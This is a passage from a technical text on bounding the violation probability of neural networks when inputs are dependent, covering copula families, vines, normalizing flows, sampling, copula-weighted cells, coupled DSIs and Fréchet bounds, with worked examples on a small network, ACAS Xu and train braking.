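Suppose a network must raise an alarm only when both its inputs are extreme. It can do this by outputting the smaller input, which takes a single ReLU because $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. If both inputs are on the quantile scale and an output above 0.99 counts as a violation, the violation probability is the probability that both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles, which is $1 - 2(0.99) + C(0.99, 0.99)$. For the Gumbel copula with $\theta = 2$, $C(0.99, 0.99) = 0.99^{\sqrt 2} = 0.9859$, so the probability is 0.0059.

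The table gives the result of this calculation for several copulas, along with the result for the opposite corner. Its Clayton, Gaussian, t and Gumbel copulas all have $\tau = 0.5$. *Boosting Distributional Copula Regression* (Hans, Klein and colleagues, 2022) uses the same Clayton, Gaussian and Gumbel parameters to illustrate how the copulas' shapes differ.

| Copula | Parameter | Both above 99th percentile | Both below 1st percentile | $\lambda_U$ | $\lambda_L$ |
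|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence ($\tau = 0$) | none | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Clayton | $\theta = 2$ | 0.0003 | 0.0071 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian | $\rho = 0.71$ | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0 | 0 |
| t, $\nu = 4$ | $\rho = 0.71$ | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel | $\theta = 2$ | 0.0059 | 0.0015 | 0.59 | 0 |

Even with both marginals exact and the correct value of tau, an analyst can therefore be wrong by a factor of 20, the ratio between the Gumbel and Clayton results. Replacing each level $u$ in the Clayton copula with $1 - u$ moves its strong tail to the upper corner and widens the range to between 0.0003 and 0.0071.

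*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls Gaussian copulas a poor choice for extreme events. In this example, the Gaussian copula gives less than half the Gumbel probability at the 99th percentile. At the 99.9th percentile it gives 0.00017 against 0.00059, a factor of 3.5, and the factor keeps growing because only the Gumbel copula has upper tail dependence. However, zero tail dependence describes only the limit, and at the 99th percentile the Gaussian probability is still 27 times the probability under independence.

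The choice of family hardly matters if the output is the maximum of the two levels instead of the minimum. The violation probability is then 0.02 minus the figure in the table, or 0.014 for Gumbel and 0.020 for Clayton. Engineering studies compare families on larger problems, where the choice can decide whether a design counts as safe.

### Vines for more than two inputs

The Gaussian and t copulas extend easily to many inputs through a correlation matrix, but the t copula uses the same degrees of freedom for every pair. The standard Clayton and Gumbel copulas are more restrictive, since one value of $\theta$ gives every pair the same dependence. They would not suit, for example, a collision-avoidance system with two speed estimates that fail together and an angle that is almost unrelated to either.

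Vine copulas solve this by combining copulas of two inputs at a time. For three inputs with densities $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, one possible vine gives the joint density

$$f = f_1 f_2 f_3 \cdot c_{12} \cdot c_{23} \cdot c_{13|2}.$$

Each $c$ is a copula density, the factor by which dependence raises or lowers the probability density relative to independence. The factor $c_{12}$ joins inputs 1 and 2, and $c_{23}$ joins inputs 2 and 3. The last factor, $c_{13|2}$, describes the dependence that remains between inputs 1 and 3 once input 2 is known, so it applies to their quantile levels conditional on input 2. Each factor can come from a different copula family. Most applications assume that the function $c_{13|2}$ is the same for every value of input 2. This assumption keeps the model manageable but may be false.

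The price is the number of choices. A vine for $d$ inputs has $d(d-1)/2$ two-input copulas, which is 10 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 36 for the nine inputs of the rocket-landing controller. The order of conditioning also matters. Coblenz, Grothe and colleagues (2026), in *Copulas and deep learning*, a review, give the number of possible vines as

$$2^{(d-2)(d-3)/2} \cdot \frac{d!}{2},$$

which is 480 for five inputs and about 380 billion for nine. They describe the choice of a good structure as an open problem, for which practitioners use heuristics.

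### Fitting a copula to data

The usual method starts with ranks. Given $n$ joint observations, the analyst ranks the values of each input separately and divides each rank by $n + 1$, which gives an estimated quantile level without assuming any form for the marginals. Dividing by $n$ would give the largest value a level of exactly 1, where some copula densities are infinite. The analyst then chooses a family and finds the parameter that maximises the likelihood,

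$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln c_\theta(\hat u_{1j}, \hat u_{2j}),$$

where $\hat u_{1j}$ and $\hat u_{2j}$ are the estimated levels in observation $j$. For one-parameter families, a quicker method is to compute tau from the data and solve for the parameter. A sample tau of 0.5, for instance, gives $\theta = 2$ for Gumbel.

An analyst can test the fit by comparing the fitted copula with the empirical copula, whose value at $(u, v)$ is the share of observations whose quantile levels are at or below $u$ and $v$ respectively. Simulating many datasets from the fitted copula, and refitting the copula to each one, shows how far apart the two would be by chance alone. For many inputs, Coblenz and colleagues describe training a neural network to map the data's quantile levels to two uniform variables. The analyst then feeds samples from the fitted copula into the network and checks whether the outputs are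 also uniform.

These steps give little information about the tails. With 1,000 observations, the expected number above both 99th percentiles is 5.9 under the Gumbel copula with $\tau = 0.5$ and 2.7 under the Gaussian one. A count of four has a probability of about 0.14 under the Gumbel copula and 0.15 under the Gaussian, so it hardly favours either. Directly estimating the Gumbel probability of exceeding both percentiles to within 10% (one standard error) would take about 17,000 observations at the 99th percentile and 170,000 at the 99.9th.

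Likelihood estimation uses all the observations, so it estimates the parameter far more precisely than this. But most observations lie in the middle of the distribution, and the fit is extrapolated from them into the corner using the copula family's formula. The resulting tail probability can have a small standard error and still be wrong by a factor of two or more. A goodness-of-fit test may not reveal the problem either. For example, the values of the Gumbel and Gaussian copulas at (0.99, 0.99) differ by only 0.003, although one gives more than twice the joint exceedance probability of the other.

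Coblenz and colleagues find that deep learning research uses the Gaussian copula very often, and suspect this is because it is familiar and has a convenient density. They note that the t copula also has a closed-form density and allows tail dependence. If the data are not enough to identify the right copula family, it is safer to run the verification with several families than to rely on the best-fitting one.

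### Discrete inputs

Suppose again that each of two sensors reads too high with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and code a fault as 1 and a correct reading as 0. Each distribution function takes only the values 0, 0.9 and 1. All copulas agree on the edges of the unit square, so the joint distribution of the faults fixes the copula at only one interior point, where $C(0.9, 0.9) = 0.81$. The independence copula satisfies this constraint, and so do many others. One of them divides the square into four blocks at 0.9, gives each block its probability under independence, and makes the two levels comonotone within each block. Its Kendall's tau is 0.67, although the faults are independent.

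*A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) reports that several authors see no major practical consequences in this non-uniqueness. They are right if the analyst only wants to reproduce the observed joint distribution, because every copula that fits it gives the same violation probability. But these copulas can give different probabilities when the marginals change. If wear raises each sensor's fault probability to 0.2, the probability that both fail is 0.04 under the independence copula and 0.12 under the block copula, and the original data cannot show which is right.

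Kendall's tau becomes less reliable too. *Novel Tau-Informed Initialization for Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Copulas with Discrete Margins* (2025) explains that ties pull tau towards zero and limit the values it can take. If one cause produces both faults, the sensors always agree, but tau is only 0.18 because two observations are concordant only when one has the faults and the other does not. Tau-b corrects for ties by dividing tau by the probability that two observations differ, which gives 1 in this case.

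A common workaround adds uniform noise to each discrete input, which makes it continuous and gives a unique copula. Geenens objects that this copula is only one of those that fit the original discrete inputs. For two binary inputs, he recommends the odds ratio, $p_{00}p_{11}/(p_{01}p_{10})$, where $p_{01}$ is the probability that the first input is 0 and the second is 1. The odds ratio does not depend on the marginals, and the two together determine all four probabilities. The Bayesian network in the census benchmark of Boetius and colleagues also avoids having to choose a copula, because it specifies the probabilities of discrete values directly.

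### Images and learned density models

Digital images are also discrete, usually with 256 brightness levels per pixel. Adding noise to each level works well for pixels that vary a lot. But in images of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are almost always black, so nearly all the variation in their quantile levels would come from the added noise. The number of inputs is also a problem, because a vine for 784 pixels needs 306,936 two-input copulas. Pairs of pixels are also an awkward way to describe the position of a pen stroke.

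A normalizing flow is often a better choice for such inputs. It is an invertible neural network $T$ that turns a simple random vector $z$, such as independent standard normal variables, into a realistic input $x = T(z)$. If $p_Z$ is the density of $z$, the density of $x$ is

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(T^{-1}(x)) \left|\det \frac{\partial T^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant accounts for how much $T^{-1}$ stretches or compresses space around $x$. Training adjusts $T$ so that the observed images have high density. To verify a network $f$, one can then analyse $f(T(z))$, whose inputs are independent if the components of $z$ are. The linear layer that Boetius and colleagues added for correlated normal inputs is the simplest case, $T(z) = Az + \mu$.

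*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a flow designed for this purpose. It is built from ReLU layers, so existing verifiers can process the flow and the network together. Its determinant is constant, so the most probable inputs correspond exactly to the most probable values of $z$, which linear constraints can describe. If a verifier proves that a set with probability 0.99 under the flow contains no violation, the violation probability under the flow is at most 0.01.

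Such a bound is only as good as the flow. In the 2026 version of the paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested flows trained on handwritten digits. The distance of the transformed images from the centre had almost exactly the intended distribution, but their directions failed the tests, and only about half of the dimensions passed a check for symmetry. They conclude that the set of likely inputs probably covers the real images but also contains unrealistic ones. Because the verifier behaved erratically, they restricted the inputs in their verification experiment to a box containing less than 1% of the intended set.

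A model can also combine flows and copulas, using one flow for each marginal and another for the copula. Coblenz and colleagues criticise several such models for not ensuring that the copula flow has uniform marginals, as a copula must. They also point out that heavy-tailed distributions have been difficult to model with flows, and that there is little theory about which learned models can represent tail dependence.

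A flow trained directly on the inputs learns their marginals and dependence together. This is convenient for images, where nobody knows either in advance. But when the inputs come from a few sensors with known error distributions, an engineer who uses a flow loses the main advantage of a copula, the ability to hold those distributions fixed and recompute the violation probability under different assumptions about dependence.

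## Computing the probability when the copula is known

The marginals and the copula together determine the violation probability, but there is rarely a formula for it. An analyst can sample from the copula, rewrite the inputs in terms of independent ones and run an existing verifier, or divide the input space into cells and weight each cell by its copula volume. Sampling gives an estimate with a confidence interval, while the other two methods can give sound bounds.

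### Sampling from the copula

To generate each input for a sampled estimate, the analyst draws quantile levels $u_1, \dots, u_n$ from the copula and sets $x_i = F_i^{-1}(u_i)$.

Drawing from the common copula families is easy. For a Gaussian copula, one draws correlated normal values and applies $\Phi$ to each. For a Clayton copula, one draws a single gamma variable $V$ with shape $1/\theta$ and an independent exponential variable $E_i$ for each input, and sets

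$$u_i = \left(1 + \frac{E_i}{V}\right)^{-1/\theta}.$$

A small $V$ makes all the levels low at once, which gives the copula its lower tail dependence. For a vine, one draws the levels in sequence, each from its distribution given the earlier ones.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the violations are. In the earlier example, a violation occurs when both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles, which has probability 0.0059 under the Gumbel copula. In 10,000 runs, the analyst can expect about 59 violations and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0044 to 0.0074. If the thresholds are raised to the 99.9th percentiles, the probability falls to 0.00059 and the expected number of violations to about six. If exactly six occur, the 95% interval is 0.0002 to 0.0013.

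For a small violation probability $p$, the relative standard error after $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Estimating $p$ to within 10% therefore takes about 100 violations, or $100/p$ runs. If $p$ is one in a billion, $10^{11}$ runs are needed, which takes more than a day at a million runs per second. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so an image with 784 pixels needs no more runs than two sensors do for the same $p$.

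Importance sampling reduces the number of network runs needed by drawing more inputs from the region where violations occur and giving each a smaller weight to compensate. In the earlier example of two standard normal inputs with correlation 0.5, where a sum of 4 or more is a violation, centring the draws on (2, 2) instead of (0, 0) gives the same precision with about 36 times fewer runs. But the analyst has to know where the violations are. If a network has two separate unsafe regions and the draws concentrate on one of them, the estimate will probably be too low and its standard error misleadingly small.

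Sampling is also harder if the marginals are p-boxes. *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs* (Gray, Forets and colleagues, 2024) points out that simulation then needs an outer loop over possible distributions and an inner loop over samples from each. Drawing boxes instead of points avoids the double loop. Each level $u_i$ gives the interval from $\overline{F}_i^{-1}(u_i)$ to $\underline{F}_i^{-1}(u_i)$, and a worst-case verifier checks the box that these intervals form. The share of boxes that certainly violate the property estimates a lower limit on the violation probability, and the share that may violate it estimates an upper limit.

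*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) proves that samples propagated through a ReLU network represent the output uncertainty accurately if they cover the input p-boxes densely enough. The paper also bounds the error and applies the method to ACAS Xu, partly to gauge how loose the bounds from set-based methods are.

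### Rewriting the inputs as independent ones

A normalizing flow learns a map $T$ from independent variables $z$ to dependent inputs $x = T(z)$, so that a verifier can analyse $f(T(z))$. If the copula is known, the analyst can derive such a map instead of learning it.

The Rosenblatt transformation builds such a map one input at a time. It sets the first input to its quantile at an independent uniform level $v_1$, and each later input to its quantile at level $v_i$ given all the inputs before it. For the Clayton copula, the second quantile level is

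$$u_2 = \left[1 + u_1^{-\theta}\left(v_2^{-\theta/(1+\theta)} - 1\right)\right]^{-1/\theta}.$$

With $\theta = 2$ and $v_2 = 0.5$, this gives the median of $u_2$ for a known $u_1$, which is 0.013 if $u_1 = 0.01$ but only 0.79 if $u_1 = 0.99$. A very low first input therefore almost guarantees a low second one, while a very high first input has a much weaker effect.

For jointly normal inputs, the map is the linear layer that the revised branch-and-bound paper places in front of the network, and $z$ consists of independent standard normal variables. If two standard normal inputs have correlation 0.5, the layer's matrix $A$ has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). The analyst can also multiply this matrix into the network's first layer, and the verifier then needs no other change. In the small network with hidden neurons $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, the first neuron becomes $\max(0,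 0.5z_1 - 0.866z_2)$ and the second becomes $\max(0, 1.5z_1 + 0.866z_2)$.

The Nataf transformation extends this to other marginals joined by a Gaussian copula by setting $x_i = F_i^{-1}(\Phi((Az)_i))$. Engineers often know the correlation between the inputs, which differs from the correlation between the underlying normal variables. For two uniform inputs to have a correlation of 0.5, the normal variables must have a correlation of 0.518. For two lognormal inputs of the form $e^Z$, it must be 0.62. Two such lognormal inputs cannot have a correlation of −0.5, because their correlation is only −0.37 even when the normal variables have a correlation of −1.

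These maps are nonlinear, so a verifier for ReLU networks cannot process them directly. One solution is to divide the range of each $z_i$ into pieces and enclose the curve between two straight lines on each piece. Between $z = 1$ and $z = 1.5$, for example, two parallel lines 0.007 apart enclose $\Phi$. The resulting bounds are sound if the analysis allows every value between the lines. If the analyst instead replaces the curve with a single line on each piece and ignores the difference, the bounds apply to a slightly different input distribution. The ReLU-based flow of Abu Zaid and colleagues needs no such approximation, but its copula comes from the training data.

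Normal variables are also unbounded, and many verifiers accept only bounded inputs. The analyst can restrict each $z_i$ to [−5, 5] and add the probability of the excluded values to the upper bound. With two inputs, that probability is about one in a million, so the upper bound cannot be lower than that unless the analyst widens the range.

Replacing the network with a linear function is much faster. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, do this for leaky ReLU networks, whose neurons multiply negative values by a small slope (here 0.01) instead of setting them to zero. They linearise the network at the mean input, so that output $j$ becomes $m_j + q_j \cdot z$, where $z$ is the input's random deviation from its mean. If $Q$ is the covariance matrix of $z$, the covariance of outputs $i$ and $j$ is $q_i Q q_j^\mathsf{T}$. They use a Gaussian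 copula to approximate the joint distribution of the outputs. In their tests, the results agree closely with simulation even for large input deviations, which they attribute to errors cancelling as they pass through the layers.

That agreement does not extend to every network or to rare violations. One counterexample is a leaky version of the small network in which $y_2$ is the sum of the two hidden neurons, $x_1$ is normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and $x_2$ has mean 0 and stays within [−1, 1]. Both hidden neurons are negative at the mean, so the linearised output is $0.02x_1$ and practically never reaches 2. The real output reaches 2 whenever $x_1 \ge 1$, which has probability 0.023.

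### Weighting cells by their copula volume

The analyst can also divide the input space into cells without transforming the inputs. The marginal distribution functions map each cell to a box of quantile levels, and the copula volume of that box is the cell's probability. A worst-case verifier then classifies each cell as safe, unsafe or undecided. As in branch and bound, the total probability of the unsafe cells is a lower bound on the probability of an unsafe output, and the total probability of the undecided cells is the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

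In the small network, for example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uniform on [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], and the first output is $y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. Suppose that $y_1 \le -1$ is a violation. Working through the cases shows that a violation occurs when $x_2 \ge 0.5$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, so it depends on both inputs.

Dividing each input's range into four equal slices gives 16 cells. The cell with $x_1$ in [1, 2] and $x_2$ in [0.5, 1] is entirely unsafe. The cell with $x_1$ in [0, 1] and $x_2$ in [0.5, 1] is undecided. The others are safe, apart from edges that have probability zero. The bounds are therefore

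$$C(0.75, 0.75) - 0.5 \;\le\; P(y_1 \le -1) \;\le\; C(0.5, 0.75) - 0.25.$$

The table gives these bounds for several copulas, with the lower ones rounded down and the upper ones rounded up.

| Copula | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermonotone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independence | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| Clayton, $\theta = 2$ | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.190 |
| Gumbel, $\theta = 2$ | 0.165 | 0.223 | 0.209 |
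| Comonotone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row uses the same classification of the cells, so an analyst can run the verifier once and compare many copulas with little extra computation. A transformation, by contrast, changes the network whenever the copula changes.

Splitting only the undecided cells tightens the bounds. Dividing the one undecided cell into four equal parts raises the Gumbel lower bound from 0.165 to 0.201. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues could do this for a copula with a closed form, such as Clayton or Gumbel, if the marginals also have closed forms.

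The volume that a copula assigns to a box combines the copula's values at all $2^n$ corners, where $n$ is the number of inputs. That is 32 values for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 512 for the nine inputs of the rocket-landing controller, but about $10^{236}$ for an image with 784 pixels. When the inputs are independent, these values are not needed because the volume is the product of each input's probability of lying in its interval.

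Precision is also a problem with a Gaussian copula, because it has no closed form and software usually computes its values by numerical integration with an estimated error. When Goubault and colleagues analysed one ACAS Xu property with independent inputs, they divided the five input ranges into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 slices, giving 600,000 cells with an average probability of 0.0000017. If each Gaussian copula value had an error of one in a million, the combined error from a cell's 32 corners could exceed the cell's probability. The final bounds are sound only if the analyst can bound these errors.

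Gray and colleagues developed a method that uses copula-weighted cells with p-box marginals for systems governed by differential equations. They first compute guaranteed enclosures of the reachable states, then use the weights to bound the probability of failure. With only a set of initial states, such an analysis can conclude only that the failure probability is 0, is 1, or could be anything from 0 to 1. Adding the marginals and the copula can give narrower intervals, such as 0.1 to 0.2.

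They also describe a version that needs less computation, in which the focal elements are nested. Every probability interval it produces includes 0 or 1. This matters less for safety properties, because an analyst who wants to show that violations are rare needs only the upper bound.

### Carrying dependence through the layers

In the methods described so far, the copula describes only the inputs, and the verifier treats the network as a whole. In a January 2026 seminar talk, Goubault and colleagues presented a method that updates the copula at every layer. They represent each neuron by a DSI (a list of intervals with probability masses) and join the neurons in a layer with a discrete copula, a step they call "coupling" the DSIs.

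The method starts with the input cells and their copula volumes. The quantile levels at the corners of each box are the cumulative masses of each input's DSI.

In the affine step, the method uses interval arithmetic to compute an interval for every neuron in the next layer from each input cell, and gives that interval the cell's mass. An index map records which intervals each cell maps to. The table below shows the result for the first layer of the small network, with two slices per input and independent inputs. Each neuron's intervals are numbered from 1 to 4 in increasing order, and the last column gives each cell's interval numbers, one per neuron.

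| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Mass | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | Output cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 0] | 0.25 | [−2, 1] | [−3, 0] | (2, 1) |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 1] | 0.25 | [−3, 0] | [−2, 1] | (1, 2) |
| [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | 0.25 | [0, 3] | [−1, 2] | (4, 3) |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | 0.25 | [−1, 2] | [0, 3] | (3, 4) |

Four intervals for each neuron give 16 output cells, but only four have any probability mass. Treating the two neurons as independent would spread the mass over all 16, including cells the network cannot reach.

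The method then rebuilds a copula for the new layer. The copula's value at a grid point is the total mass of the cells whose numbers do not exceed those of the point. At (0.5, 0.5), for instance, the masses of cells (1, 2) and (2, 1) add up to 0.5. The independence copula would give 0.25, so the two neurons are strongly dependent although the inputs are independent.

Goubault and colleagues describe the rebuilt copula as exact on this grid. The masses of the numbered cells are exact, but the dependence between the neurons' actual values may not be. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ have a median of 0, and they are both at or below 0 when $x_1 \le -|x_2|$, which has probability 0.375. The true copula is therefore 0.375 at (0.5, 0.5), not 0.5. They differ because the intervals overlap, so a value from interval 1 can be larger than a value from interval 2. The probability bounds remain sound,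 since each mass stays with intervals that contain the corresponding outputs. For interpreting the network, however, the rebuilt copula is an approximation that depends on the number of slices.

An activation function such as the sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, is simple to handle because it is strictly increasing. The method applies it to both ends of every interval and leaves the masses and the copula unchanged. ReLU is harder because it maps every negative value to 0, so the probability of all those values collects at 0. The copula is then no longer unique at probability levels below this total. If the marginals are imprecise, the total is also uncertain.

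To avoid evaluating the copula there, the method merges intervals. The version that Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues published in June 2026 merges all intervals whose lower end is at or below 0 into one, which runs from 0 to the largest of their upper ends. Intervals above 0 stay as they are. In the table above, every interval for both neurons has a lower end at or below 0, so each neuron is left with the single interval [0, 3]. This merging discards all the information about probability, so the bounds on $P(y_2 \ge 2)$, where $y_2$ is the sum of the two neurons, are 0 and 1. The method needs enough slices to keep many intervals above 0.

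### The benchmark on the small network

Goubault and colleagues tested the method on the probability that $y_2 \ge 2$. They compared it with uncoupled DSIs, which do not track the dependence between neurons, and with zonotopes, which follow each input cell through the network separately.

| Inputs | Slices per input | Uncoupled DSIs | Coupled DSIs | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
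| Uniform | 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.35] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| Uniform | 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0.23, 0.27] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| Uniform | 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0.248, 0.252] | [0.25, 0.251] |
| Normal | 10 | [0, 0.27] | [0, 0.98] | [0, 0.1] |
| Normal | 100 | [0, 0.186] | [0.05, 0.23] | [0.06, 0.07] |
| Normal | 1,000 | [0.003, 0.182] | [0.064, 0.093] | [0.066, 0.067] |

With uniform inputs and 100 slices, coupling reduces the interval's width from 0.47 to 0.04 because it adds the two hidden neurons separately for each cell. If both neurons are positive, their sum is $(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1$. Interval arithmetic does not cancel the $x_2$ terms, so for a slice $[a, b]$ of $x_1$ and a slice of $x_2$ with width $w$, it gives $[2a - w, 2b + w]$ instead of $[2a, 2b]$. This error of $w$ at each end shrinks as the slices narrow. At 100 slices, this calculation gives bounds of about 0.24 and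 0.26, so the published interval is only one slice wider at each end. Uncoupled DSIs must allow combinations of the two neurons from different cells, and more slices do not remove the resulting error.

With normal inputs and 10 slices, coupling worsened the upper bound from 0.27 to 0.98, probably because of merging. Suppose the standard deviations are 2/3 and 1/3 and all slices have equal probability. The top slice of $x_1$ is then [0.85, 2] and the top slice of $x_2$ is [0.43, 1], so their difference ranges over [−0.15, 1.57]. Since this interval includes 0, the method merges it with all the negative intervals, giving [0, 1.57]. The same happens to the other neuron. Even a cell in which both neurons are certain to be 0 then has a sum between 0 and 3.15, so it counts as a possible violation. With 10 equal slices of uniform inputs, each merged interval is only [0, 0.6], so the sum stays below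 2.

Both DSI results are sound bounds on the same probability, so an analyst can combine them. For normal inputs and 100 slices, the combined interval is from 0.05 to 0.186, which is narrower than either interval alone.

The benchmark does not measure the effect of dependence between the inputs, however, because $x_1$ alone determines whether $y_2 \ge 2$. Three cases prove this:

- If $x_1 > |x_2|$, both neurons are positive and $y_2 = 2x_1$, which is at least 2 exactly when $x_1 \ge 1$.
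- If $|x_1| \le |x_2|$, then $y_2 = x_1 + |x_2|$. Since $|x_2|$ is at most 1, this reaches 2 only when $x_1 = |x_2| = 1$.
- If $x_1 < -|x_2|$, both neurons are 0.

The event $y_2 \ge 2$ is therefore the same as $x_1 \ge 1$. With uniform inputs, its probability is 0.25 under every copula. The benchmark shows how well each method tracks the dependence that the network creates between its neurons. The property $y_1 \le -1$ on the same network would also test input dependence, because its probability ranges from 0 to 0.25 depending on the copula.

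Goubault and colleagues describe the performance of coupled DSIs as on par with zonotopes. This is roughly true for uniform inputs, but for normal inputs with 1,000 slices, the coupled interval is 29 times as wide as the zonotope interval and took 3.9 seconds to compute, against 1.7. They acknowledge that the method needs more computation, that its ReLU step is very conservative and that interval errors grow with network depth. However, it handles any strictly increasing activation function and represents the outputs jointly, so it can bound the probability that several conditions hold together.

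They list combining copulas with zonotopes as future work. Handling dependence between the inputs alone should require little new theory. Their zonotope method weights each input cell by the product of its slices' probability masses and keeps that weight fixed as the cell passes through the network. Replacing the product with the cell's copula volume would account for dependent inputs and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. Keeping a copula at every layer is useful mainly when the analyst wants to know how the neurons or outputs depend on each other.

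### Train braking

Goubault and colleagues also applied coupled DSIs to networks that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System (ETCS). The inputs are the positions of two trains, $x_1$ and $x_2$, one of which is stationary, and the speed $v$ of the moving train. The networks have one to eight layers with sigmoid activations and were all trained on the same data. The output $y_0$ is a score for not braking, and $y_1$ is a score for braking. The decision is to brake when $y_0 - y_1 \le 0$, so its probability depends on how the two outputs vary together.

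For this case study they cite *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022), which verifies sigmoid networks without probabilities. iSAT is a solver that repeatedly splits and narrows intervals until it proves that no violation exists or finds a small box that may contain one. Grundt and colleagues added a rule that applies the sigmoid and its inverse directly to the ends of an interval and rounds the results outward, so that floating-point errors cannot exclude a real violation. This rule was at least as fast as building the sigmoid from simpler operations in all their benchmarks, and both were clearly faster than enclosing the curve in boxes of width 0.5. Coupled DSIs need the same interval calculation for every sigmoid neuron, and outward rounding would also protect their bounds from floating-point errors.

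The probabilistic study has four scenarios:

| Scenario | Positions | Speed | Advice under the ETCS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both in [0, 50,000] | [0, 150] | depends on the inputs |
| B | as in A, but with $x_1 > x_2$ | [0, 150] | depends on the inputs |
| C | $x_1$ = 15,000 and $x_2$ = 35,000 | [25, 150] | never brake |
| D | both in [0, 800] | [25, 150] | always brake |

Goubault and colleagues modelled each scenario first with precise uniform distributions and then with imprecise Gaussian ones. They published the braking probabilities as charts, without printed values. Under the rules, a correct network should give a braking probability of 0 in scenario C and 1 in scenario D, whatever the distribution within the ranges. These two scenarios are therefore a good check on the networks and on the tightness of the bounds, but they cannot show the effect of input dependence. Scenario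 C also has only one varying input, the speed.

Scenario B is the exception, because its constraint makes the positions dependent. If both positions are uniform and independent before the analyst imposes $x_1 > x_2$, the constraint gives them a correlation of 0.5 and a Kendall's tau of 1/3. It also changes their marginals, and the mean of $x_1$ rises from 25,000 to about 33,300 while that of $x_2$ falls to about 16,700. An analyst who kept these new marginals but assumed independence would assign a probability of 1/6 to $x_1 < x_2$, which the scenario rules out.

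## Bounding the probability when the dependence is unknown

If an analyst knows each input's marginal but nothing about how the inputs depend on each other, the violation probability has a smallest and a largest possible value over all copulas, and sound bounds must enclose both. A formula gives these values for a sum of two inputs. For other networks, an analyst can bound them by linear programming over cells.

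### Two events

Let the events $A$ and $B$ have probabilities $a$ and $b$. The Fréchet inequalities limit the probability that both occur and the probability that at least one does:

$$\max(0, a + b - 1) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(a, b),$$

$$\max(a, b) \le P(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1, a + b).$$

The probability that two events both occur is at most the probability of the less likely one. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, it is also at least the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Each limit is reached under some dependence between the events. George Boole studied such limits in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004).

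Suppose that each of two sensors fails with probability 0.001. The probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.001, and independence gives 0.000001. The probability that at least one fails is between 0.001 and 0.002, and independence gives 0.001999. Assuming independence therefore gives almost the worst case if one failure is enough to cause a violation, but it can understate the risk by a factor of 1,000 if a violation requires both. Redundant sensors are meant to ensure that a violation requires both to fail, and Ferson and colleagues note that common causes often dominate random hardware failures in engineering practice.

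### From events to copulas

Applying the first inequality to the events $U_1 \le u$ and $U_2 \le v$ proves that every copula of two inputs lies between $W$ and $M$. For $n$ inputs, these Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are

$$\max(u_1 + \dots + u_n - n + 1,\ 0) \le C(u_1, \dots, u_n) \le \min(u_1, \dots, u_n).$$

The upper bound is a copula for any number of inputs, but the lower bound is a copula only for two. With three inputs, consider the box where every level is between 0.5 and 1. The lower bound equals 1 at the top corner, 0.5 at the three corners with one level at 0.5, and 0 at the other four. The volume of the box is therefore 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, which cannot be a probability. At each point, some copula still attains the lower bound, but no copula attains it everywhere. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) reviews several competing definitions of extreme negative dependence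 for three or more variables, whereas extreme positive dependence has only one accepted definition.

Even with two inputs, the copulas that bound $C$ need not give the smallest and largest volumes of a box. The box with $U_1$ between 0.5 and 0.8 and $U_2$ between 0.6 and 0.9 has volume 0 under the countermonotone copula and 0.2 under the comonotone one. But each side has probability 0.3, and the box has volume 0.3 under a copula for which $U_2 = U_1 + 0.1$ whenever $U_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.8.

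### Why trying the two extreme copulas is not enough

Computing the violation probability for comonotone and for countermonotone inputs gives its bounds if a violation means that both inputs exceed some limit, or that at least one does. This method fails if a violation means that the sum of the inputs exceeds a limit, even though comonotone inputs give the sum its largest variance.

Suppose again that two inputs are standard normal, with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 4$ as the violation. If the inputs are countermonotone, their sum is always 0, so the violation probability is 0. If they are comonotone, a violation requires both to be at least 2, which has probability 0.0228. The largest violation probability under any dependence is 0.0455, twice the comonotone value.

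To derive it, split the threshold into two parts, $s$ and $4 - s$. If the sum reaches 4, then $x_1$ reaches $s$ or $x_2$ reaches $4 - s$, since otherwise the sum would be too small. By the Fréchet inequality for "or", the violation probability is at most $P(x_1 \ge s) + P(x_2 \ge 4 - s)$. This holds for every split, so the analyst can choose the best one. Splitting the threshold into 1 and 3 gives 0.160, and splitting it into 2 and 2 gives the minimum, 0.0455. A similar argument gives a lower bound, because the sum certainly reaches the threshold if both inputs reach their parts. For any two inputs and any threshold $z$,

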